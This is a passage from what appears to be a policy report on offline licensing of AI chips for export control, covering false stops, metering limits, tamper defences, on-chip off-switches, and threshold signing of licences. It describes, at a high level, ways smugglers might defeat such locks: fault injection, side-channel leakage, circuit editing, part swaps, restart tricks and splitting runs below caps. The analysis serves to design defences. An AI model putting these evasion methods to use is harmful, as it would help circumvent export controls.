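A licensed chip could stop wrongly because of a false tampering alarm, a fault in the meter or a damaged licence file. No public figures exist for how often this would happen, so the following rate is only an illustration.

Suppose each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrongful stop on any given day. A single chip would run for about 270 years, on average, between wrongful stops. But in a training run on 16,384 chips, the chance that none of them stops on a given day is 0.99999 to the power of 16,384, or about 85%, so at least one chip stops on about 15% of days, roughly once a week. With 100,000 chips, at least one would stop on about 63% of days.

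In a synchronised run, each stop can interrupt all the chips. The operator then has to replace the stopped chip and go back to the last saved copy of the work. If the run saves a copy every hour, each interruption wastes half an hour on average, or about 8,200 chip-hours across the cluster, plus the time to restart. To reduce this to one interruption a year, each chip's daily chance of stopping would have to be about 1 in 6 million. The target is harder to meet in Petrie's 2025 design, because one faulty block can spoil the chip's results. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, even meeting the original rate of 1 in 100,000 would require each block to make only one mistake in a billion days.

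The calculation assumes that chips fail independently. If a shared cause stopped them all together, spare chips would not help. For example, NVIDIA's documentation for its licensing software says that a machine cannot get a licence if its clock and the licence server's clock differ by more than 10 minutes. A common cause is that one of them has not adjusted for daylight saving time. If the server's clock is wrong, every machine that depends on it could be refused a licence at about the same time. Cycle counts avoid this fault, but a bad batch of licences or a bug in new firmware could have the same effect.

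An owner therefore needs to learn about a bad licence before the current one runs out. In Petrie's 2024 design, a running chip looks for its next licence only when the meter reaches zero. Verifying the next licence when a tenth of the allowance remains would be safer, because the owner of a chip on a 6.8-day licence would then have about 16 hours to get a replacement. The chip should still wait until zero to record the new licence as used, so that the owner does not lose two licences if the power fails in those 16 hours. Large sites could also stagger their renewals, so that a faulty batch shows up on a few chips first.

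A grace period gives the owner more time by letting the chip run briefly after its licence expires. In Nvidia's software, the 20-minute grace period begins when the virtual machine starts, so a restart would presumably bring another 20 minutes. Under the same rule, a smuggler could keep restarting an AI chip to run it without any licence. To prevent this, the chip could allow a grace period only if it has used a valid licence since it was last switched on, and subtract the extra use from the next licence. A chip unplugged and shipped abroad would then get no grace period. A diverted chip that never lost power would still get one, so the issuer should treat a 6.8-day licence with 16 hours' grace as a licence for seven and a half days.

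### One large job or many small ones

Even a perfect meter records only its own chip's activity, so its reading may not distinguish one large training run from many small jobs. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of their maximum rate, 16,384 H100s would reach that total in about 18 days, and each chip would use fewer than three licences of 10¹⁵ cycles. The meters could show the same readings if the chips spent those 18 days on thousands of unrelated small jobs.

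A cap on each chip has the same weakness. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that a developer could split one large training run into many smaller ones, each below the cap. The issuer knows how many licences it has given each company, so it can work out an upper limit on the size of any job the company ran on its own chips. It cannot tell from this whether the company ran a job that large. Heavy traffic between chips is a clue to a large training run, but running a finished model across several chips also produces it, and newer training methods need less of it.

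To measure a whole job, the chips would have to pass on their counts with their results. *Toward a Global Regime* describes a proposal in which each chip's secure processor attaches a receipt to its output, showing how much computation went into that output. If one chip does 5 units of work and sends the result to a second, which does 7 more, the receipt on the second result shows 12 units. An auditor could trace the receipts for a finished model back to its random starting point and add up the total. Petrie and Aarne work through a design for counting operations across many chips this way. Their design needs secure processors that can authenticate one another's messages, which is much more than a licence check requires.

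This limit matters little for export control, because a smuggler has no right to use the chip for a job of any size. But for an agreement that restricts large training runs, licences on individual chips would have to be combined with other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for such rules.

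## Protecting the check from physical tampering

An owner who cannot forge a licence, load altered firmware or reset the meter can still attack the hardware. All the protections described so far assume that the circuits work as designed, and a smuggler with a private workshop can try to make them behave differently. No known defence makes this impossible, so designers can only make each chip more expensive to unlock and tampering easier to notice.

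O'Gara and colleagues define the terms for these defences. Tamper-resistant hardware raises the cost of an attack beyond what some attackers can pay. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't stop it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys. "Tamper-proof" means that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to succeed, so the same chip could be tamper-proof against a small company but not against a state.

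### Three settings

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being caught. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Setting | Attacker | Example | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very keen to avoid discovery | A company that wants to skip the paperwork in a country with effective courts | Signed firmware, secure boot and legal penalties |
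| Covertly adversarial | Spends heavily but still wants to avoid discovery | A company or state that has agreed to inspections | Tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and doesn't mind discovery | The final buyer of smuggled chips, or a state that has abandoned a treaty | Hardware that disables itself when attacked, or that is expensive to unlock chip by chip |

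Tamper evidence works in the covert setting because being caught would harm the attacker. Petrie and Aarne compare this kind of cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped alter cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests. A company that altered its AI chips would also have to trust its staff to keep quiet, and inspectors would become suspicious if it claimed to have lost more than a few chips.

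Smuggling a chip changes the kind of adversary that holds it. In the Malaysian case, the shell company was a covert adversary while the 2,400 chips were in the local data centre, because it was trying to fool inspectors. Once the chips reached China, their new holder faced no inspections, so a broken seal would not have mattered. Any protection would have had to come from the chips themselves.

Ansari groups attackers by their resources instead. Commercial firms mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded private groups can also carry out physical attacks on selected chips. States can use specialised laboratories, but altering thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive even for them. Ansari concludes that protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and private groups, and should ensure that tampering by a state leaves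 detectable evidence. The model for the second aim is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material.

That standard works for a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but not for export controls, because a country that receives smuggled chips has not agreed to let anyone examine them. For those chips, protection has to come from making the attack expensive.

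### Four kinds of physical attack

| Kind of attack | What the attacker wants | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Induced fault | To make the chip accept a bad signature or skip a check | Repeated checks, random timing and sensors |
| Leakage measurement | To learn a secret from the chip's power use, timing or emissions | Storing no secret, or disguising its effect on the measurements |
| Circuit editing | To remove or bypass the check | Many copies of the check, placed beside essential circuits, and a sealed enclosure |
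| Replacement of parts | To swap out a component that the check relies on | A check inside the AI chip, and parts that verify one another |

An attacker can induce a fault by disturbing a chip so that it miscalculates at a useful moment. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot. A common defence is to run important steps several times, in sequence or in parallel, and stop if the results differ. The attacker then has to cause the same error every time. Randomly varying the timing makes that harder, and a sensor that detects the disturbance can wipe the remaining allowance.

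Leakage measurement works because a chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. A licence check that uses only a public key has no secret to leak, but a chip that signs reports for the issuer does, as do some of the alternative designs in Petrie's 2025 paper. The usual defences are to make every calculation take the same time and to "mask" the secret by splitting it into random pieces, so that no single measurement depends on the whole. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining masking and redundancy with physical unclonable functions. If every chip has a different secret, an attacker who extracts one still has to repeat the work on the next.

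Circuit editing is the most direct attack, since it changes the chip itself. Chipmakers need tools that can examine and modify finished chips to diagnose failures, and attackers can use the same tools. O'Gara and colleagues report that this equipment is getting cheaper. But the features on advanced chips are shrinking and the layers of wiring above them are multiplying, which makes a particular circuit harder to find and alter. The added complexity also makes a backdoor in the design easier to hide, because auditors have more to search.

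The parts around the chip may be easier to reach. According to O'Gara and colleagues, there were reports in November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres, which shows that cards can be taken apart and reassembled on an industrial scale. This is a particular concern if a licensing scheme on the H100 would rely on the Microchip controller beside the GPU. One defence is to pair the components, so that each checks the others' identities and will not work with a substitute.

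Much of what engineers know about these defences comes from smart cards and other small, low-power chips. AI chips draw hundreds of watts or more and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for tests on high-performance hardware, and suggest starting with reprogrammable chips if AI chip makers will not cooperate.

### The cost of a usable chip

A smuggler who wants thousands of working chips cares about the average cost of unlocking one. Suppose the smuggler spends F on research and then tries to unlock n chips. Each chip costs p to buy and c to work on, so the whole project costs F + n(p + c). If a share y of the chips still works afterwards, the smuggler ends up with n·y usable chips. Dividing the total cost by that number gives:

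Cost per usable chip = F/(n·y) + (p + c)/y

The table compares two attacks on 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each. Both need $10 million of research. All the figures are illustrative.

| Attack | Work per chip (c) | Share that survive (y) | Cost per usable chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class break | $50 | 100% | $31,050 |
| Separate physical attack on each chip | $20,000 | 50% | $102,000 |

The class break might be a firmware flaw that lets the owner skip the licence check. Finding the flaw is expensive, but using it on one more chip costs almost nothing. The lock adds $1,050 to the price of a chip, of which $1,000 is the chip's share of the research. In the separate attack, the smuggler has to buy two chips and work on both to get one that functions, which costs $100,000 plus $2,000 for research.

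Making the research harder helps little if the smuggler has enough chips. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. If such a project spent its whole budget finding a class break and used it on 10,000 chips, each usable chip would cost about $130,000. But Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 466,000 chips into China in two years. If the $1 billion were spread over that many chips, the research would add only about $2,100 per chip, and the total would fall to about $32,200 per chip.

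A designer therefore gains more by increasing the work needed to unlock each chip or the number of chips that the attack destroys. Destroying chips is especially effective because they are expensive. If half are destroyed, a smuggler pays $60,000 for each working chip before paying for research or labour. If unlocking a chip also took a specialised machine a day, one machine would need more than 27 years to unlock 10,000.

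The formula does not show whether $102,000 is enough to deter anyone. That depends on what a buyer would pay for an unlocked chip, and what it would cost to rent computing power abroad or use Chinese chips instead. The formula also assumes that the smuggler pays full price for the chips. If they were stolen, destroying half of them would cost the smuggler much less.

### The record of phones and consoles

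Makers of phones and game consoles have long tried to stop customers from running unapproved software on devices they own. CNAS cites the iPhone's hardware as a working example of such a control. Chris Rohlf (2024), of the security blog struct, agrees that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects users' keys, has largely withstood attacks in recent years. The start-up locks on phones and consoles have a more mixed record.

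| Device | First sold | How long the start-up lock held | What ended it | Could the maker patch devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones with chips introduced from 2011 to 2017 | 2011 | Two to eight years, depending on the model | A programming mistake in the boot ROM | No |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | About four years | A mistake in how Sony made its signatures | Only if the owner installed an update |
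| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | About a year | A programming mistake in the boot ROM | No |
| Xbox One, original model | 2013 | About 12 years | An induced fault during start-up | No |

The iPhone and Switch cases show how much damage a small mistake in unchangeable code can do. Apple and Nintendo could correct the code only in later hardware. The iPhone mistake was present in seven generations of Apple's chips before anyone published it.

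Sony's mistake let outsiders work out a private key from its published signatures. Sony could move consoles to new keys with an update, but owners who refused it kept consoles that accepted software signed with the old key. If a licence issuer's key were stolen, smugglers would likewise refuse the update and keep chips that accepted forged licences.

The Xbox One is the most encouraging case. Its lock held for longer than most AI chips stay in use, and the attack made public in March 2026 requires physical work on each console. But a console costs a few hundred dollars, and few people would spend millions to run unapproved software on it. Rohlf makes the same objection to the iPhone comparison, arguing that anyone trying to escape an export control would invest far more than people have spent on unlocking phones.

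A more recent test involved a much cheaper product, the RP2350 processor from Raspberry Pi, a maker of small computers. The company offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip, and announced in January 2025 that several people had succeeded. Because it had paid people to report the weaknesses, it learned about them early and could correct them in a later revision of the chip.

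Consoles also attract hobbyists who publish the security flaws they find. A smuggling ring that learned to unlock AI chips would have good reason to keep the method secret, so a lack of reported breaks would be weak evidence that a licence check was secure.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the guarantee processor, the AI chip and its memory in one enclosure, so that all data and instructions pass through the processor. The design is called flexHEG because authorised parties could update the rules the processor enforces.

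The design can support many kinds of rules, including limits on the size of a training run. For offline licensing, the guarantee processor would verify each licence and pass data to the AI chip only while some of the allowance remained. The AI chip itself would need few changes, which Petrie and Aarne argue makes the design easier to adapt to new chips. They also argue that outsiders could audit a small, open-source processor much more easily than a whole GPU.

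The enclosure must detect an attack and respond before the attacker reaches the circuits. One method is to embed a fine mesh of wires in the walls and continuously measure its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Another is to fill the enclosure with radio waves and monitor how they reflect. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, light or radiation. A battery keeps the sensors working when the main power is off, including while the chip is in transit.

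How a chip should respond to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. If it guards a customer's data, deleting the keys is enough. A smuggler wants a working chip and has no use for those keys, so a licensed chip has to disable itself permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through important circuits, the chip could change thousands of one-time programmable bits that it needs to run, or a thin layer of reactive material on its surface could destroy it with heat. Capacitors could be added to existing designs, but the programmable bits have to be part of the chip from the start, and the reactive material is still experimental.

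A physical unclonable function built into the enclosure would need no battery, because breaking the enclosure would destroy the key that decrypts the chip's firmware. But the firmware is the same on every chip, so if a chipmaker employee leaked an unencrypted copy, every smuggler could use it. For licensing, permanently damaging the chip is therefore a stronger response to tampering.

False alarms are also expensive, because the tamper response destroys the chip. If the enclosure wrongly destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. That may be tolerable when the chips cost $3 billion in total, but a faulty batch of sensors could destroy many more at once. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

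#### Heat, cables and repairs

Sealed enclosures already protect some cryptographic equipment. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for such equipment, and knew of no public break of any of them. Researchers once extracted a key from an older IBM device by exploiting a flaw in its software, without opening the enclosure.

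AI chips are much harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for tampering. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and the fast links between chips as obstacles, since both have to cross the enclosure's boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. In a liquid-cooled system, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

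Data that crosses the boundary should also be encrypted, or an attacker could read or change it on the way. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take work equivalent to about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all the traffic to and from its memory would take about 11%. Keeping the memory inside the enclosure avoids the need to encrypt memory traffic, and dedicated circuits could encrypt the traffic on the links.

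Repairs are also a problem, because opening an enclosure to fix a chip looks the same as attacking it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. With one chip in each enclosure, an operator can discard a faulty unit and keep the others. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design, but it would need spare chips inside. An attacker who opened it would also gain access to dozens of chips at once, which lowers the attacker's cost per chip in the formula.

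#### What the design assumes

The guarantee processor has to be free of serious bugs, because one flaw in its firmware would let an attacker unlock every chip without touching an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different makers and following the majority. This protects against a fault or backdoor in one processor, but not against a firmware flaw that all three share.

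The design also relies on the enclosure to detect every practical way of breaking in. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, but cannot say what this would cost per device. Regulators need that figure most, because a cost of $20,000 per device could still deter smugglers, but $50 could not. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

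### Thousands of off-switches inside the chip

Petrie's 2025 off-switch builds the protection into the AI chip, so it does not need an enclosure. Up to 10,000 small security blocks are spread among the ordinary circuits, and each block checks its own licences. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing its share of the chip's calculations, which makes the results useless.

Checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors in each block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

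The large number of blocks makes physical attacks unreliable. Suppose a smuggler can disable one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With a success rate of 99.99%, about 37% of the chips would survive. The smuggler would then have to buy nearly three chips on average for each one unlocked, which would cost about $82,000 before any research or labour.

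Petrie adds several defences to the individual blocks. Designers can place the security circuits beside the essential ones, so that an edit is likely to damage both. They can also put some blocks in hard-to-reach places, such as a layer inside a stack of memory chips. Blocks that run their checks at different, random times are harder to disturb all at once. An enclosure around the chip could add further protection.

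Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough once designers have added fault detectors, constant-time calculations and masking. But constant-time calculations and masking protect secrets, and Petrie's main type of block does not hold any. Fault detectors would still need extra transistors, and so would protecting the alternative blocks that do hold secrets. Even if every block needed 80,000 transistors, though, 10,000 blocks would use only 1% of an H100's transistors.

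A flaw shared by all the blocks is a more serious danger. The calculation above treats each block as a separate obstacle, which is reasonable for circuit edits. But if the signature check had a logical flaw, the same false licence could work on all 10,000 blocks of every chip, so having many blocks would provide no protection. Petrie proposes mixing several types of block, which would help only if the types were different enough not to share the flaw and enough blocks of each type guarded essential work.

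It is also unclear how many blocks an attacker has to defeat. The paper refers to "every single security block" in one place and to a majority in another. An H100 contains many copies of the same computing unit, and a smuggler might be satisfied with half of them. The auditors looking for ways around the blocks would also have to check how much of the chip could run with only some blocks disabled.

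Both designs depend on honest manufacturing. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by adding a backdoor during design or production than by editing finished chips, because the backdoor would affect an entire production run. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single method of checking how a chip was made gives enough protection, and they recommend layering several. FlexHEG has an advantage because its guarantee processor could be a separate, simpler part. The off-switch blocks are spread throughout a proprietary chip, so auditors would have to examine much more of the design.

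The two approaches could complement each other against smuggling. The enclosure would keep tools away from the chip, and the blocks would make the chip hard to unlock if someone got through the enclosure. The combination would still depend on a correct signature check and on the issuer keeping its private keys safe.

### Does the lock have to be nearly perfect?

Rohlf argues that a hardware control of this kind "must be near perfect to provide long term value". A state that wanted to unlock AI chips could buy many samples, study the firmware and try to steal the source code. Designers should therefore assume that attackers will find any flaw that exists. Patches would not solve the problem, because the chips' holders would not want to install them.

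One programming error in the licence check could lead to a class break and make the fuses, enclosures and tamper sensors useless. This strengthens the case for keeping the check small and separate from the GPU's main firmware.

Protection can be weaker against attacks that someone has to repeat on every chip. Rohlf himself says that the cost of the best available attack should at least grow with the number of chips. He contrasts a general software flaw with having to use custom equipment to extract a different key from each device. A design that requires this of attackers can fail many times in a laboratory and still make smuggling unprofitable. Petrie and Aarne similarly think flexHEG needs to be secure enough that cheating costs most attackers more than they would gain.

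Inspection can make up for some weaknesses in the hardware. CNAS suggests tamper-evident chips as an intermediate step for places where someone can occasionally examine them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that relies mainly on guards, access controls and inspections, with seals and hardware keys as additional layers. This system could work with existing chips. These methods require access to the building, so they can protect a declared data centre but not chips that have already disappeared, though they could still alert the issuer that the chips were gone.

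Short product lives also limit the damage from an attack. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts about three years, or that a new generation arrives every two. If each generation corrects the flaws in the last, attackers have to start again each time. An attack that takes two years to develop could be used for only one year of a chip's three-year life. If the flaw is in firmware, rollback protection and compulsory updates could shorten that time further.

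But a new chip generation helps only if the vulnerable part changes. Apple's boot ROM mistake lasted through seven generations, and a chipmaker would have good commercial reasons to reuse a security circuit that appeared to work. Old chips also remain useful after new ones arrive. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor goes on sale. Its chips could run finished models for longer.

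The slow replacement of old chips is also a problem for the lock. Rohlf points out that a control does little if buyers can get equally capable chips without it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all leading designs might take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for some time after that, so secure ones would displace them at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. Until then, a lock that raises the cost of a new chip to $102,000 will mostly encourage smugglers to buy older ones.

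## Who signs the licences

Offline licensing relies on two private keys. The chipmaker signs firmware with one, and the licence issuer signs licences with the other. A smuggler who can get genuine signatures has no reason to attack a chip's hardware, and anyone who steals either key could unlock every chip that accepts its signatures.

### Two signing keys

When firmware performs the licence check, the maker's firmware-signing key is more powerful than the issuer's licence-signing key. If release 5 of the firmware keeps the computing units off until it has verified a licence, the maker can delete that step in release 6 and sign the result. Secure boot will accept release 6 because the signature is genuine. A less obvious change could make the meter count only one cycle in ten, or make the firmware accept licences from a second issuer. The original issuer would find out only by inspecting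 the new release.

The issuer's key lets its holder grant or withhold use of a chip, but not control the chip's firmware, read the owner's data or change the chip's calculations.

| | Firmware key | Licence key |
|---|---|---|
| Usual holder | Chipmaker | Licence issuer |
| What a thief could do | Remove or rewrite the licence check | Sign licences for any chip |
| What the holder could refuse | Repairs and new features | Further use of the chip |

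A check built into fixed circuits keeps the two powers apart. New chips with a firmware check could get some of the same protection by requiring two signatures on each release, as Caliptra does, with the issuer providing the second. The maker then could not remove the check on its own. A reviewer at the issuer might also catch a mistake like Nvidia's in 2021, when the company released a driver without its mining limit. But a slow issuer would delay urgent repairs.

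### Maker, regulator or several parties

The maker could start issuing licences soonest, since it already knows the chips' IDs and deals with the buyers. But it would upset a customer each time it refused a licence. Petrie therefore suggests that a regulator approve the licences and the maker only distribute them from its existing servers.

A national regulator can check an application against intelligence and criminal investigations that the chip maker never sees. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which already decides on export licences. But if it signed the licences, foreign buyers would depend on the US government to keep their data centres running, and one stolen key would still be enough to forge licences.

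Petrie proposes to address theft by requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. The regulators could come from different countries, or one could be an independent body.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, go further and let the people affected by an AI agent decide. Supporters and objectors pay into opposing funds. If support exceeds opposition by enough, the agent gets a signed licence for computing time, up to a separately set safety limit. The formula favours the side with more people. Five supporters who pay 4 units each count for 100, while one objector who pays 36 counts for 36. The scheme excludes catastrophic or irreversible harms. It might suit a city's own AI agent, but export decisions often depend on secret evidence that voters could not weigh.

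### How two-of-three signing works

The simplest way to share the power to sign is to give three parties a signing key each. The chip stores all three public keys and accepts a licence with valid signatures from any two of the parties.

Threshold signing gets a similar result with one public key. The parties hold shares of a single private key, and any two can sign without assembling the whole key. The toy key from the first section shows how. The private key was 7, the licence's hash was 28, and the signature was 19, the remainder after dividing 28⁷ by 33.

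Suppose parties A, B and C share that key. For A and B, the 7 splits into 2 and 5. A raises 28 to the 2nd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 25. B raises 28 to the 5th power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 10. Multiplying the two remainders gives 250, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 33. This is the same signature as before, so the chip cannot detect that two parties made it. For A and C, the 7 splits into 3 and 4, and for B and C, it splits into 1 and 6.

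The toy shares reveal a little about the key, because A can tell that it is larger than 3. Real shares are random numbers about as long as the key, so a single share reveals nothing useful. The parties also need a safe way to create the shares. If one computer makes the key and splits it, anyone who copies the key from that computer can sign alone. Some protocols avoid this by letting the parties generate their shares jointly.

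With two-of-three signing, a thief who steals A's share cannot sign anything with it alone. The parties can then create three new shares of the same key and destroy the old ones, which makes the stolen share useless without an update to the chips. This is a large advantage for offline licensing, because a diverted chip will never load a revocation. If the parties had three separate keys instead, the thief could use A's key to provide one of the two signatures required by that chip for the rest of its life.

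If A refuses to sign or loses its share, B and C can still issue licences. They can also work together to replace a lost share.

| Rule | Keys or shares a thief needs | Refusals or losses that stop all licences |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that each year, each party has a 1% chance of having its share stolen and a 1% chance of losing it. Under the two-of-three rule, the chance of two thefts in the same year is about 1 in 3,400, and so is the chance of two losses. Requiring all three shares cuts the chance of a successful theft to one in a million, but raises the chance that licensing stops to about 3%. These figures assume that the parties fail independently, but if all three use the same signing software, one flaw could expose every share.

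The rule also determines who can shut chips down. Suppose the United States, Japan and the country hosting the chips each hold one share. Under a two-of-three rule, Japan and the host country could license chips that the United States wants stopped, while the United States and Japan could cut the host country off. Making the US share compulsory would prevent the first outcome, but it would let the United States stop the chips on its own, which is what the host country fears most. Cryptography can enforce whichever arrangement the governments choose.

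### Issuing a licence

The maker registers each chip at the factory by sending the issuer the chip's ID, model and first buyer, plus its public key if it can sign reports. The issuer rejects applications for any chip ID that is not registered. When an owner sells a chip, both the buyer and the seller have to report the sale, or the chip will look stolen when the new owner first applies for a licence.

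The owner then applies for licences by sending the chips' IDs. Petrie suggests the issuer could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. The issuer has to confirm who sent the application, or a thief could apply in the registered owner's name.

Staff could not review every licence, because a million chips on 6.8-day licences would need about 147,000 licences a day. Staff would have to approve companies and sites, and let software renew licences for the chips registered there. They could then concentrate on unusual cases, such as two companies applying for the same chip, or a large site that never reports a broken chip.

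Inspectors can check a small sample if the issuer picks the chips. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips at a site and shipped 2,400 of them abroad. An inspector who asks to see 20 chips, chosen at random by ID, has a 99.6% chance of asking for at least one that is missing. The visit also has to be a surprise. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating items first (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

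Once the issuer has approved a request, it signs the licence inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without revealing the private key. The module cannot distinguish honest requests from fraudulent ones, so an intruder who controls the computer that sends the requests can get genuine licences without stealing the key. The module should therefore enforce some limits itself, such as a maximum allowance and a maximum number of licences per chip. Two-of-three signing has the same weakness if one signer automatically signs whatever another has approved, because an intruder then needs to fool only the first signer.

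The issuer can also keep its main key offline and use it only to approve temporary working keys. A certificate signed with the main key might allow one working key to sign licences 10 to 22 for chips 4000 to 4999. At 6.8 days each, those 13 licences would last about three months. If someone stole the working key, they could unlock only those thousand chips, and only for those 13 licences. This limit needs no clock or revocation message, so it works on diverted chips too. The chip would have to check the certificate as well as the licence, and reject any licence that grants too large an allowance.

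A licence can be downloaded or carried into an air-gapped site on a disk. It doesn't need to be kept secret in transit, because it works only on the chip it was issued for. But someone who blocks delivery for long enough can stop the chip.

At renewal, the issuer checks whether the owner has passed inspections and reported any sales. If some chips are missing, it can refuse to license those and keep renewing the rest. An owner who disputes a refusal needs a decision before the saved licences run out. The issuer could provide short licences during an appeal, unless it has strong evidence that the chips are already gone.

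### Leaked keys, lost keys and outages

An issuer may not notice that someone has stolen its key, because offline chips do not report the licences they accept. The first sign could be a seized chip with a licence the issuer has no record of signing. The issuer therefore needs a complete log of its signatures, stored where an intruder on the signing computer cannot edit it.

If the signing key is destroyed, even honest owners' chips stop once their saved licences run out. Backup copies prevent this, but each copy can also be stolen. With two-of-three signing, the parties can lose one share and still sign licences, and no one has to keep a full copy of the key.

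If every share of the signing key is lost, only chips that keep the issuer's public key in firmware can recover, by loading a new key from the maker. The same ability to replace the key also lets the maker undermine licensing.

The issuer could also prepare for its own closure by leaving a very large final licence for each chip with a trustee. Each licence would work on only one chip, and the issuer could leave out licences for chips it knows are missing, but the full set would still be extremely valuable to a thief. Releasing firmware without the licence check would be simpler, but one leaked copy could unlock every chip.

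Outages are less serious if owners have licences in reserve. One spare 6.8-day licence per chip would give the issuer 6.8 days to repair its system before the first chip stopped.

### The fears of foreign buyers

A country that runs its banks or hospitals on licensed chips would have to trust the government issuing the licences for as long as it used the chips. That government could threaten to stop renewals during a trade dispute, or demand information about customers as a condition of renewing. A few weeks of saved licences would give the country time to object, but not to replace a data centre.

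The issuer could promise to refuse licences only on published grounds and let buyers appeal to a court. Longer reserves would help more, because the buyer could keep using them even if the issuer broke its promise. But a six-month reserve would also let a smuggler use the chips for six months. A share of the signing key protects the buyer's government only if that government can find enough other key holders to reach the threshold.

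Sharing the signing key doesn't remove suspicion of the chip itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that one bloc of countries could exploit a deliberate flaw in a licence mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. They note that the US National Security Agency has long been suspected of planting weaknesses in encryption standards, including the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest either designing the security parts jointly and justifying every design choice, or fitting each device with a processor from each rival bloc and locking the device if their outputs differ. The second option would prevent either bloc from secretly granting permission, but each could still stop the chip by changing its own processor's output.

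China has already shown how a buyer might react. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, so even a proposal to add controls gave China a reason to question chips sold without them. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied there was one.

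Five days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that a built-in control would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He accepted optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, but export-control licensing could not be optional.

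Reber's objection applies best to a chip that obeys a remote command to shut down. A chip with offline licensing has no such command for a hacker to send, and someone who stole the issuer's key could use it to enable chips but not to disable them. The objection is still partly right, because an attacker who disabled the issuer for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it. Several issuers and a reserve of licences would make such an attack harder. For a buyer who fears the issuing government, though, a withheld renewal differs from a shutdown command mostly in how long it takes to stop the chip.

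Reber compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. The chip would have encrypted phone calls while allowing the US government to decrypt them with legal authorisation. Two agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, so that neither could decrypt calls alone.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user of the US government's Clipper chip could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This was possible because the chip verified the data that gave the government access with a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. Few people outside government bought the chip, and the administration abandoned it within a few years.

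Dividing the Clipper keys between two agencies of the same government did little to reassure people who distrusted that government. A licence issuer with three signing offices in Washington would have the same problem abroad. The comparison is limited, because a licence key, unlike a Clipper key, would not expose private conversations or reveal anything about a chip's work. Many buyers of advanced AI chips also have few good alternatives, whereas phone users could choose other encryption.

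Distrust could cost American chipmakers sales. Beijing also objects to US chip controls in general, and in July 2026 it denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If buyers switched to chips without licences, the United States would lose revenue and influence over how those buyers used AI. How many would switch depends on how good the alternatives are.

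### Sales that licensing could allow

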